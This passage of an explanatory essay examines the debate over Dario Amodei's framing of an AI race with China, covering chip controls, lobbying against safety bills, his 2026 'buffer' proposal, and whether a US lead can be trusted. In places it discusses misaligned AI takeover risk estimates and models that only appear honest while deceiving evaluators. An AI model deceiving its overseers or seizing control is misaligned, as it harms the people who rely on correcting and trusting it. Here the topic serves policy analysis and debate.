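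If Amodei had persuaded the administration, it would have tightened the controls. He might still have helped convince it that there was a race, and his op-ed with Pottinger was addressed to it. But many others were making the same case. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

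### Safety rules and the fear of China

There is clearer evidence that people used China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a Meta-funded group called the American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI started a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

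Nobody has shown how much these campaigns changed the outcome, since legislators had other reasons to oppose the bills. Amodei's essay can't have affected SB 1047, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, before the essay appeared. Altman had already told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American companies enough for China or someone else to get ahead.

By agreeing that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone, Amodei may have made that argument harder to answer later. He heads a company known for its caution, so opponents of regulation can quote him and leave out his case for export controls.

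The argument about China also doesn't address what most supporters of a pause want. Astral Codex Ten quotes PauseAI, which Alexander considers the most extreme campaign group of its kind, as saying it mainly wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China would have to sign. The prospect of China racing ahead is a reason to doubt that such a treaty would work, but not an objection to a pause that binds both countries.

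### Whether cooperation came to look naive

If race talk made cooperation harder, officials would probably turn down talks because of it, or politicians would suffer for proposing them, as some politicians have. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

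Talks between the United States and China continued, however. In November 2024, a month after Amodei's essay, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The week Transformer published its article, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. Hostility towards China makes these talks politically risky, but that hostility has many sources, including trade and Taiwan, and an essay about AI adds little to it.

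### Chips, money and copying

A LessWrong post called *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* rejects the charge almost entirely. The post says it is hard to believe that Anthropic affected China's pursuit of AGI except through distillation, in which Chinese developers trained new models on the answers of Anthropic's better ones. Anthropic tried to stop this when it found out.

The dates support this view. DeepSeek released V3 about eleven weeks after Amodei published his essay, so its engineers must have begun the work before he wrote about an entente. China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI seven years before the essay. Companies in both countries also expect to make a lot of money from AI, and both governments can see without Amodei's essay that a technology useful for weapons and surveillance matters.

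Several commenters in Hubinger's thread also cared more about Anthropic's products than its statements. One said an ideal Anthropic would, among other things, avoid substantially accelerating the arms race, and thought the real company had failed to do so. Another argued that Anthropic should not push the frontier of capabilities even to pay for alignment research, because it would have to be very sure that the research required doing so, and it probably did not. On this view, Anthropic could speed up the race each time it released a better model, even if it published nothing about China.

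A third commenter wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began largely because their founders feared that someone else would reach AGI first and impose their values on the world. People have a strong reason to hurry if they see AGI as a route to godlike power, but not if they see it as a doomsday device. If that is right, belief in a race did help to cause one, but mostly among the founders of American companies, years before Amodei wrote about China.

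None of this rules out a small effect, and the original commenter had asked only whether Anthropic was partly responsible. A small effect could matter if China's leaders were close to undecided. In the invented example from the debate over Tegmark's essay, restraint is the better American policy only if the chance that China would hold back is above 57 percent. If talk of military superiority lowered that chance from 60 to 50 percent, restraint would become the worse policy. But nobody knows how close to undecided China's leaders were, or whether they had read Amodei.

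### What counts as a race

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Alexander had questioned whether AI was a race at all. He argued that nobody really won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but the balance of power stayed much the same, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has slightly worse planes.

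Alexander allowed one exception, an AI that could improve itself so quickly that it went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight. A country six months behind might then find that its rival had fusion and starships. But nobody would have time to correct such a system as it changed, and everyone he knew who believed in this scenario also expected it to end in disaster. He concluded that there was no need to win if AI was an ordinary technology, and that hurrying was the worst thing to do if it could improve itself that quickly. He complained that people called AI just another technology when someone raised alignment, but called it a race when someone proposed a delay.

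One commenter replied that cars had been a race. The American lead lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, through two world wars, and the German army still depended heavily on horses in the second. The commenter also thought, as Aschenbrenner later did, that a large lead leaves room for safety. Another reader objected that Germany had less industry and less oil to begin with, so its shortage of trucks came more from economic weakness than from losing a technology race.

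Amodei's position falls between Alexander's two cases. He doesn't expect an overnight leap, but he expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of biology into five or ten. If military technology also advanced ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead would be worth about twenty years of ordinary progress. That is the low end of the gap Aschenbrenner saw between the two sides in the Gulf War, and a much bigger disadvantage for the side behind than having a slightly worse bomber. The tenfold speedup is a generous assumption, since weapons have to be built and tested as well as designed.

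Alexander also doubted that it would matter much who won a race to a superintelligence that stayed under human control. He argued that Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. He thought almost any ruler who wasn't a sadist would let people enjoy the abundance. He did not think that changing who made the decisions was worth a higher risk of extinction. This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's view, and it rests on a guess about how a dictator would behave with nothing left to fear.

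### Making AI a matter of national security

In February 2025, an international relations student argued on the EA Forum that Amodei and Aschenbrenner had treated one of the discipline's most disputed ideas as obvious. Amodei had preferred a unipolar world to a bipolar one. Kenneth Waltz, one of the field's most influential theorists, thought a world with two evenly matched powers was more stable, because each can watch and respond to the other. The student feared that a larger American lead would make other countries work harder to undo it.

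The essay's main idea is securitisation, the process by which people turn a political problem into a security threat. Scholars who use the term think a technology's properties don't determine in advance whether it becomes a threat, so how people talk about it matters. The student thought it better to treat particular things as threats, such as the open release of very dangerous models and some military uses, than to treat all Chinese progress as one. Commentators worried a great deal about the Chinese company DeepSeek after it released R1, but paid much less attention when OpenAI rated its o3-mini a "medium" risk for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level.

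In the essay, the student agreed with Amodei that China's government was authoritarian and aggressive, but objected to a strategy that relied entirely on an American victory. The student thought export controls could exist alongside cooperation, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission while restricting military technology.

A reader asked whether this message had any chance under an administration that saw foreign policy as zero-sum. The student replied that the biggest uncertainty was whether technology companies were shaping Trump's hostility to China or adapting to it, and guessed that they were mostly adapting. If that guess is right, a different essay from Amodei would have changed little in Washington, though it might have changed what people in AI safety were willing to support.

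Mateusz considered what the United States would do with a lead that was large but not decisive. It might attack China before China caught up, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, though it had similar reasons to. It might sabotage Chinese data centres with cyberattacks. The best-known precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare against a weaker target. Mateusz argued that if the United States is unwilling to do either, it will have made China more hostile to gain an advantage it won't use.

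Amodei could answer that he wants a lead mainly to deter China and bargain with it, which requires no attack. The Soviet example supports his argument, because America's nuclear lead protected Western Europe for a time without a war. But it also supports Mateusz's, because the Soviet Union responded by building more weapons until it caught up.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, Tegmark published *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* on LessWrong. He divided the community into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who don't want to race at all. He wrote that the first camp usually calls superintelligence inevitable because of some combination of China, capitalism and weak regulation. He thought this camp tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while the second tended to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

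Tegmark's test was a public statement he had helped to organise that month. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new one, and none did. He admitted that working for such a company did not determine which camp a person was in. Someone at one of them had told him they would have signed if it weren't for the effect on their career.

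Some people in this dispute don't fit the division well. Amodei thinks superintelligence is coming and wants democracies to have it first, but he also sees value in laws that bind every American company. Mowshowitz supports export controls but thinks racing to superintelligence would probably be a disaster.

On LessWrong, the main objection was to the title. One commenter said it was fine to point out a major disagreement, but bad form to ask people which side they were on, because that encourages them to make a belief part of their identity. Another described the community as a lot of confused people in a complicated field who disagreed about one policy and could still change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply post, called the framing counterproductive and proposed another. Tegmark and others had made much the same complaint about Amodei, that describing two sides in a contest can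 help to create them.

A defender of the post answered that politeness had a downside. If one plan will kill everyone and the other won't, the defender argued, people need to hear that plainly, and getting the safer plan adopted may sometimes mean fighting for it or shaming its opponents.

On the EA Forum, one member concluded that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and power, was in the racing camp. Another cited a 39-vote poll of forum users. In that poll, 13 percent wanted AGI never to be built, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21 percent wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached. Other regulation was the choice of 31 percent, and only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first member replied that the people who controlled the money had not voted.

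## January 2026: Can a lead over China buy time for safety?

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay's remedy for the race with China takes up only a few paragraphs near the end, where Amodei wrote, as he had told ChinaTalk a year earlier, that a lead over China could allow time to make AI safe.

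### Amodei's buffer

Amodei asks his readers to imagine advising a major government on national security in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses appears in a data centre. The geniuses might have hostile goals, or they might obey a dictator. He concedes that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. When he wrote about the danger from dictators in 2024, he assumed that somebody would solve the problem of hostile AI, so he did not have to face this conflict.

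If everyone stopped, the conflict would disappear, but Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. He argues that if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He can't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value to them and the lack of any real means of enforcement.

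Amodei does think "a slight moderation" is possible. Democracies would slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. They could then "spend" this buffer on building powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies.

Suppose American companies could build powerful AI by the end of 2027 and Chinese companies by the middle of 2028. If chip controls delay the Chinese companies by two years, the Americans can take an extra year for testing and still finish 18 months ahead. How much of their lead they can use depends on what counts as a comfortable margin. Amodei had mentioned to ChinaTalk using six months of a two-year lead, which would also leave 18 months.

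A lead over China won't help an American company slow down if it expects another American company to overtake it. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework to restrain the race within democracies, through industry standards and regulation. At Davos, the week before the essay appeared, he said he wished the world had five to ten years before AGI. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the pace would become "a question between me and Demis" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind), and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. OpenAI, Meta and xAI would also have to follow whatever they agreed, which is one reason the plan needs a law.

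The United States had neither half of the plan in place. Amodei writes that American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation that Anthropic wanted, because AI can make so much money. He calls this "the trap". Democracies would therefore have to change course to get the buffer he described, and the Trump administration had just moved the other way by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200.

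He also says in a footnote that the delay can't last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. If powerful AI takes eight or ten years to arrive, China may by then have replaced much of what the controls denied it, and the buffer could be gone.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, posted a long reply on LessWrong. He agreed with Amodei that AI poses massive risks and that humanity might manage them badly, and was glad that Amodei had said so in public. But he put the chance of misaligned AI taking over at around 40 percent, much higher than he thought the essay implied.

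Greenblatt's main reason was the speed at which AI might improve once it does most AI research itself. He thought companies might soon have systems far beyond any human, and that alignment methods no better than today's would probably fail on them. In his view, Amodei was applying conclusions from the behaviour of current models to a period when AI might make many years of progress, perhaps decades, in a single year. Greenblatt understood the main hope to be using AI systems along the way to do safety research, so that the methods improve as fast as the systems do.

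Greenblatt thought that even if Anthropic were three months ahead, which he called an optimistic case for the company, the chance of an AI takeover would be perhaps 20 percent. He thought a lead of two or three years would make the risk substantially lower if the time were used well for safety, but he considered such a lead unlikely and guessed that Amodei did too.

These figures are one researcher's judgements and were not calculated from a model. They also don't show that a three-month lead cuts the risk from 40 percent to 20. The 40 percent figure covers all scenarios, including those where a careless company leads, while the 20 percent figure assumes that the leader is Anthropic, which has a large safety team. Part of the difference may come from who is ahead rather than how far ahead they are.

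The lead over China in early 2026 was between Greenblatt's two cases. In February, Mowshowitz's *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top* reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had become the best model with freely available weights on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index put it nine months behind the best American models, though Mowshowitz warned that the index was noisy. Even if the gap was nine months, American companies could have used only part of it for safety and stayed ahead. Anthropic's lead over its American competitors, if it had one, was even shorter.

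Greenblatt also thought Amodei strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that it would not be taking an unreasonable risk if it led the field with a small buffer. One commenter read the essay differently, pointing out that Amodei says little about whether Anthropic is three months ahead or behind. Amodei also writes that he believes legislation is the only solution to the danger of AI acting on its own, which suggests that a lot of risk remains even when the leading company is responsible.

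But the commenter accepted a weaker version of the complaint. Amodei seems to want laws that make the least careful companies behave about as well as Anthropic does and keep commercial pressure from getting worse. This suggests that Anthropic's models would be fairly safe if it could keep putting its current share of effort into safety. The commenter thought this could very well be false, and that Anthropic might have to raise that share massively. If so, a law holding everyone to Anthropic's present standard would not be strict enough.

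Amodei gives no overall probability in the essay. Scott Alexander has quoted him as saying there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or an engineered plague as well as an AI takeover. Another LessWrong commenter believed that Amodei puts catastrophic misalignment below 5 percent, and called that position indefensible. A buffer that halved the risk of takeover would lower it by 2.5 percentage points for someone who started at 5 percent and by 20 points for someone who started at 40. Greenblatt thus has more reason than Amodei to want a buffer, but it would still leave him with a 20 percent risk, so he also has more reason to look for something larger.

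### How much safety work a lead buys

Greenblatt suggested that democracies with more compute than their rival could use only as much of it as the rival does to make AI more capable, and use the rest for safety. This would slow AI development without letting the rival pass them.

Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a rival has 1. The leader puts 1 unit into capabilities, to match the rival, and 9 into safety. If the next important step in capabilities takes both 12 months, the leader does 9 × 12 = 108 unit-months of safety work before either side reaches it.

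Now suppose AI has begun to do the research, and capabilities advance ten times faster on both sides. The same step takes 1.2 months, and the leader has time for only 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 unit-months of safety work. It has kept its whole tenfold advantage in compute and lost nine-tenths of the preparation. The loss is smaller if AI speeds up safety research too, and disappears if it does so by as much:

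| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Time to the next step | Safety work done, in ordinary unit-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 12 months | 108 |
| 10 times normal | Normal | 1.2 months | 10.8 |
| 10 times normal | 5 times normal | 1.2 months | 54 |
| 10 times normal | 10 times normal | 1.2 months | 108 |

There are reasons to doubt the last row. An AI system can quickly check whether a change to a training method improves a model's test score. It is harder to tell whether a change has made a model more honest or just better at seeming honest, and people may need to check that themselves. Some problems also show up only after a model has been in use for months. Greenblatt concluded that a compute lead probably does allow a moderate slowdown, but that cutting capability research by a factor of five or ten might not gain much calendar time when it matters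 most.

The example assumes that both sides speed up together. A leader does better if it reaches automated research first and stops there. Suppose the rival is a year behind and still relies on human researchers. The leader could then put all 10 units into safety for 12 months, with AI doing much of the work, before the rival caught up. That is 120 unit-months even if AI adds nothing to safety research, and 600 if it makes the work five times faster. Once the rival has automated its research too, a month of delay uses up far more of the lead. On these assumptions, the leader should save most of its buffer for the short period when it has AI researchers and its rival doesn't.

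To do this, a company would have to recognise that moment when it came and hold back its most valuable product just as the product became able to improve itself. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought a country of geniuses would instead "very obviously" go straight on to build better AI. Amodei's questions about living alongside it for years therefore came too late, he wrote, because the world would already have passed the point of no return.

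### Whether a lead would survive theft

The pause in this example also ends early if the rival steals the leader's model on the first day. Greenblatt shared Zach Stein-Perlman's worry about stolen models and thought good enough security seemed far away. In the EA Forum post *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that security experts at major AI laboratories had told him the laboratories were "probably penetrated by the CCP already" and that China could take what it really wanted. According to the post, the companies avoid security measures that might work because those measures would slow them down against their competitors.

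This is second-hand evidence, and the experts were guessing about what Chinese intelligence could do. If they are right, a company should make better security one of the first uses of its buffer. But it can't count on having a buffer until it has improved its security, and that means slowing down while competitors may not.

Greenblatt added that the United States could also steal models from autocracies. If security stays poor everywhere, he found it unclear that the United States needed to spend anything on AI progress to keep up. This is a problem for Amodei's case for moving fast, which rests on the danger of falling behind. If either side can copy the other's best model, a country that slows down does not fall very far behind. It would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, but the United States has the advantage in chips.

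### Whether governments could verify a slowdown

Amodei's claim that stopping is untenable depends partly on there being no way to enforce an agreement. Greenblatt thought the two sides could verify and enforce a deal to slow down. He thought the best deals, which would slow AI at the most critical time, would probably be substantially harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but still doable. In his view, other deals, such as one in which each side destroys a large fraction of its compute, would be very easy to enforce and could still be very valuable.

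With the numbers used above, if both sides destroyed 90 percent of their chips, the leader would go from 10 units to 1 and the rival from 1 to 0.1. The leader would still be ahead by a factor of ten, so it could slow down without giving up its relative position. At the rate of progress Amodei estimated in 2025, each side would need about 20 months to make up for the loss through better methods alone. Inspectors can watch people crush chips, but they would find it harder to be sure that nobody has hidden a warehouse full of others. The delay would also shrink if factories quickly replaced the lost chips, so the agreement would probably have to cover factories too.

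Another commenter asked why Amodei was so much more sceptical about cooperation than about alignment. Amodei rejects "doomerism" about misalignment because it's hard to predict from first principles how AI will behave. The commenter thought it was about as hard to predict whether governments could cooperate on a slowdown, and asked how anyone knew that rivals would refuse a serious offer, or what they would do after a frightening accident.

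The same commenter estimated that if dangerous AI were five years away on current trends, freezing training runs at their present size might delay it by about seven years. According to the research group Epoch AI, companies were increasing the compute in their largest training runs four- or fivefold a year, and better algorithms were multiplying the effect by roughly three. Together these increase effective compute about 13.5 times a year. Algorithms alone would need almost two and a half years to produce the same increase, so five years of progress would take almost 12. With Amodei's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, the delay would be a little over five years.

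This is a rough calculation. Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms, so a freeze might slow that progress too, while AI that does research might speed it up. The commenter argued that chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide, and that for decades nobody could train a powerful model without them. Someone else replied that people could disguise AI systems by spreading them over many computers, and didn't expect a slowdown that began in 2026 to last more than five to ten years, though that is as long as Amodei had wished for at Davos.

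Greenblatt did not expect governments to have enough political will for any of this, though he thought a reasonable American government would pursue it strongly. His forecast was close to Amodei's, but he complained that Amodei does not separate what a sensible government should do from what he thinks governments will accept. The distinction matters to anyone trying to change policy, because persuading politicians to want a slowdown won't help if inspectors could never check it. If the obstacle is instead that politicians don't want one, Amodei adds to it by repeatedly telling them, as a well-known AI executive, that it can't be done.

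### A slight moderation

The essay mildly improved Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic, but he titled his section on its closing argument "Oh Well Back To Racing". He still supported export controls but rejected the "aggressively adversarial framing", which he did not think would lead to good outcomes. He thought the world was about to take a path likely to kill everyone, and that the head of the supposedly responsible company was offering, at most, a slight moderation. He said he broadly agreed on this with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

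His most practical criticism was that Amodei says nothing about building the capacity to slow down later. Amodei himself sees a decent chance that governments will eventually need to take much stronger action. For that, they would need to know where the chips are and have inspectors who understand data centres, which they can't arrange in a few weeks. Preparing for a slowdown would not commit anyone to one. Mowshowitz guessed that Amodei felt unable to discuss the subject in public, and advised readers not to take his silence as much evidence of his views.

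Shakeel Hashim made a similar objection about domestic law in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei wants governments to begin with transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety practices and test results, and to add binding rules if the evidence justifies them. California passed such a transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hashim asked why, if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei thinks it may be, anyone should expect legislators to pass much stricter rules in less time than they took to pass a mild one. Without binding rules, American companies are likely to use up any lead over China, and the buffer it provides, by racing each other.

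Amodei wants to start small because he thinks hasty rules often backfire. He also thinks that people who demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence helped cause the political backlash against AI safety. He cites Anthropic's experience with its self-imposed safety policy, where lines the company had thought important repeatedly looked silly in retrospect. Binding rules written in 2026 could well have the same fault, and they would be harder to change. But that is as much a reason to write rules that can be revised quickly as it is a reason to wait.

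Hashim also noticed that Amodei sometimes defends starting with transparency because it is wise and sometimes because it is all that politics allows, which lets him discuss what is politically possible without saying what he thinks should happen. Greenblatt had made the same complaint about the essay's treatment of government action.

### The burden of proof

In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Liron Shapira interviewed Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI and is one of the essay's harshest critics. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted, Stewart accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. He compared the essay with Anthropic's 2023 statement about "pessimistic" scenarios, in which making AI safe turns out to be extremely hard or impossible. Anthropic said then that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should always act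 as if it might be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In 2026, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

A lack of evidence was thus a reason for caution in 2023 but a reason to hold off in 2026. Stewart thought people running a research project that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't. He also saw a contradiction in Amodei's timetable. Amodei expects superhuman AI within a few years, yet seems to think there will be time to align it by trial and error.

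Amodei has a partial defence. The 2023 statement was about how Anthropic should behave, whereas the 2026 passage is about laws that bind people who may not believe in the danger, and who may be right. A company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than it asks the government to impose on everyone else. But this defence works only if Anthropic still follows the stricter standard. The essay's closing argument is also a justification for Anthropic to keep building powerful AI, and it includes no evidence that the world is outside the pessimistic scenario.

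Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later extended the charge to diplomacy. He argued that Amodei and people who think like him ask sceptics of alignment to prove it can't be done, but ask optimists about cooperation between governments to prove it can. Without proof of either, he said, companies build AI and nobody negotiates. Bensinger added that Amodei calls pessimism about alignment self-fulfilling, but that the term fits pessimism about cooperation better. Predicting that an AI system will be hard to align doesn't directly make it harder to align, while a government that expects its rival to cheat has less reason to offer a deal.

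Amodei could reply that wrongly expecting China to cooperate is worse than wrongly expecting it to compete, because if the United States slows down and China doesn't, the loss may be permanent. That risk is a good reason to insist on inspections, but it doesn't explain why he should assume that inspections would fail.

### Kokotajlo's alternative

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Kokotajlo, proposed a much longer delay in *AI 2040*. The group had previously published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a rapid race to superintelligence that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* agrees with Amodei that people can't prevent superintelligence for good, but argues that governments can delay it until 2040. The plan would slow down research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

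The plan depends on China's participation, and Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about it, describes a future in which the United States and China both take part. Its authors use a method they call "scenario scrutiny", which tests a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. Amodei had written that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. A detailed scenario is one way to answer him because readers can look for a step that would fail, but it can't show that either country would take the first step.

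The two plans also differ over who should be strong when the delay ends. Amodei's buffer lasts only as long as democracies stay well ahead, so he wants a wide gap between them and China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want more countries to share power, which might give China a reason to join an agreement. Sharing power would also mean giving up the dominance that Amodei thinks protects democracies if the agreement fails.

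### The case for taking the buffer

Amodei's claim to realism is easiest to defend when his plan is compared with what governments could do soon. The United States can deny China chips on its own, without a treaty, inspectors in China or trust, and American officials who don't believe in an AI takeover can support the controls for ordinary military reasons. Every other plan for slowing AI down requires either that China consent or that the United States be willing to stop alone. If the chip controls work, they add time even if diplomacy never succeeds.

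Export controls need not rule out diplomacy, either. A leader with a two-year advantage can offer to pause, and can spend months negotiating, without fearing that a short delay will make it lose everything. A rival that is falling behind has more to gain from an agreement that stops both sides. Any treaty to limit compute would also require governments to track advanced chips, which they must learn to do anyway to enforce export controls. If China cheats, the United States starts from a stronger position than it would have without the controls.

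The fear of cheating is widespread. One commenter on Scott Alexander's blog wrote that if nuclear weapons did not exist, they would want the United States to get them as soon as possible, and would not trust any agreement not to build them, because another country might do so in secret. Alexander doubted that governments had ever banned anything as economically valuable and as far along as AI, at least not competently enough for the same approach to work again.

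Alexander, replying to Bensinger, also questioned the value of delay for its own sake. He argued that a couple of extra years are pointless if people also start paying attention a couple of years later, because they will be no more alert when the danger arrives. Amodei's buffer would likewise be very useful if companies spent two years improving their security and learning to detect deception, but of little use if they spent that time selling better chatbots.

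So the defence is a strong argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for what Amodei says about stopping. One LessWrong commenter agreed with him that stopping would be very difficult, but feared that surviving without stopping might be difficult too. To show that the world has to continue without stopping, Amodei would need to compare the two difficulties, and he gives reasons only for thinking that stopping is hard. Another commenter wished he had said what would make Anthropic stop or change its strategy. He had partly answered this in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a truly convincing demonstration of danger might persuade both governments to pause.

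Alexander said he basically agreed with Amodei, but would add that the United States should try to negotiate with China and keep the chip strategy as a backup. He guessed that Amodei would add this too but wasn't optimistic about negotiating. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that the United States should still try to cooperate with China, but he left that out of the closing pages of his essay.

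## January to March 2026: Can democracies be trusted with a decisive lead?

The value of a lead over China also depends on what the leading country would do with it. Amodei writes of a coalition of democracies, but the best models belong to American companies, so his critics mostly asked about the United States. In the autumn of 2024, a LessWrong reader from neither the United States nor China began the exchange *About the US vs. China argument* under Tegmark's essay, asking whether anyone had made a case that the Americans were "the good guys". The reader preferred American culture but thought the United States more violent and reckless than China. They guessed that a serious, unselfish analysis existed, but had never come across one.

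Another commenter answered that the United States, unlike China, was a functioning democracy. If a government answers to its people, the commenter argued, public opinion will help decide how it uses AGI. Americans would benefit first, but new technologies cost almost nothing to share, and factories that largely run and reproduce themselves could make the whole world much richer. The commenter thought sharing would be practical as well as moral, as a cheap way to make friends.

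This assumes that American voters would want to share with foreigners, who have no vote. A third commenter saw no good reason to think American control would be better for everyone, whatever it meant for Americans. This commenter argued that foreign policy matters more for people who live far from both countries, and that they are more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. The defender of the United States saw some merit in this, and said they had offered only one reason why American AGI might be better in the future, which could easily be wrong.

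Past wars are an uncertain guide to how a country would use a decisive lead in AI. One participant asked whether China intervenes less because its culture is more peaceful or because it is less powerful. If it is because China is less powerful, a decisive lead would remove that restraint. American leaders have had to consider other countries' nuclear weapons since 1949, so their past conduct may not show what they would do if no other country could retaliate.

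### Whether the United States would stay a democracy

The commenter who defended American democracy also thought it "pretty questionable" that it would last. Elsewhere under *The Hopium Wars*, a reader doubted that anyone could still call the United States a democracy once superhuman AI became part of its military-industrial complex, even if the AI stayed under control. Someone replied by asking who would have the final say over such an AI, and said that if it was the president, the country would be a democracy only as long as the president wished. They had seen little discussion of how a democratic government could control an AI run by a small technical staff while remaining democratic. They sometimes joked about giving the AI to Switzerland, but worried that the power would corrupt Swiss officials too.

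The question came up again in April 2025, when Tomás B. (2025) asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had justified assuming that an AGI serving the American government would be better than one serving the Chinese Communist Party. A citizen of neither country, he suspected that the whole national security framing was wrong, but accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve a great power's interests.

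Erich Grunewald gave two reasons to prefer the United States. He argued that China's censorship would make the world less likely to learn about reckless behaviour or early warnings of disaster, as when the government suppressed information about the origins of COVID. He also thought that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits might stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power. Jackson Wagner added that China had a much smaller AI safety community. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI.

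These are good reasons to prefer that AGI be built in the United States, but they mostly concern the period before anyone has a decisive lead. The user sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence would also gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would undermine the checks and balances Grunewald relied on. Mateusz Bagiński, playing devil's advocate, suggested that an aligned AI might find a fairer way to combine people's preferences and so give them more influence than they have now, but sanyer thought it much more likely that the AI would serve whoever had created or controlled it.

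Another user, Afterimage, complained that people kept comparing American values with Chinese leaders, when they should compare the leaders of both countries. Afterimage thought America came out better on balance, and that the best argument for it was that someone else would replace Trump in under four years. That is an advantage over a system without term limits, but it helps only if powerful AI arrives after the next presidential election, or if the president cannot use AI to stay in office.

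A non-American writer on the EA Forum gave a fuller defence of an American lead in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*. The post gives less weight than usual to the party's present repression, because leaders whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech. The writer concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure. The writer's main argument is that open societies are better at moral progress, such as the growing concern in recent centuries for the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is the system of government.

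A commenter on that post was torn, but thought they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the party, despite their family's history with it. They also pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. Someone else cited a survey of over 1,000 people in which 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of Americans consistently endorsed extreme punishment that lasts forever. The first commenter doubted that the Chinese respondents had answered as carefully as the Americans. Reliable or not, the survey gives no reason to trust either population with permanent control of the world.

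### How much better an American victory would have to be

Someone can think American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance and still oppose a race to get it. The invented example from the debate over Tegmark's essay shows how large the difference has to be. Let A be the value of an American victory and C the value of a Chinese one. If China is racing, the United States gets 0.5 × (0.7A + 0.3C) by racing too, and 0.6C by holding back. Racing is better only if

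A > (0.45 / 0.35) × C, or about 1.3 × C.

In the more dangerous version of the example, racing is worth 0.05 × (0.7A + 0.3C) and holding back is worth 0.2C, so racing is better only if an American victory is more than about 5.3 times as good as a Chinese one.

Grunewald's reasons might persuade a neutral reader that an American victory would be a third better, but they would have to be much stronger to persuade that reader it would be five times better. A citizen of a third country may also choose quite different values from an American, and Amodei's plan needs the support of such countries.

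### Amodei's ranking of threats

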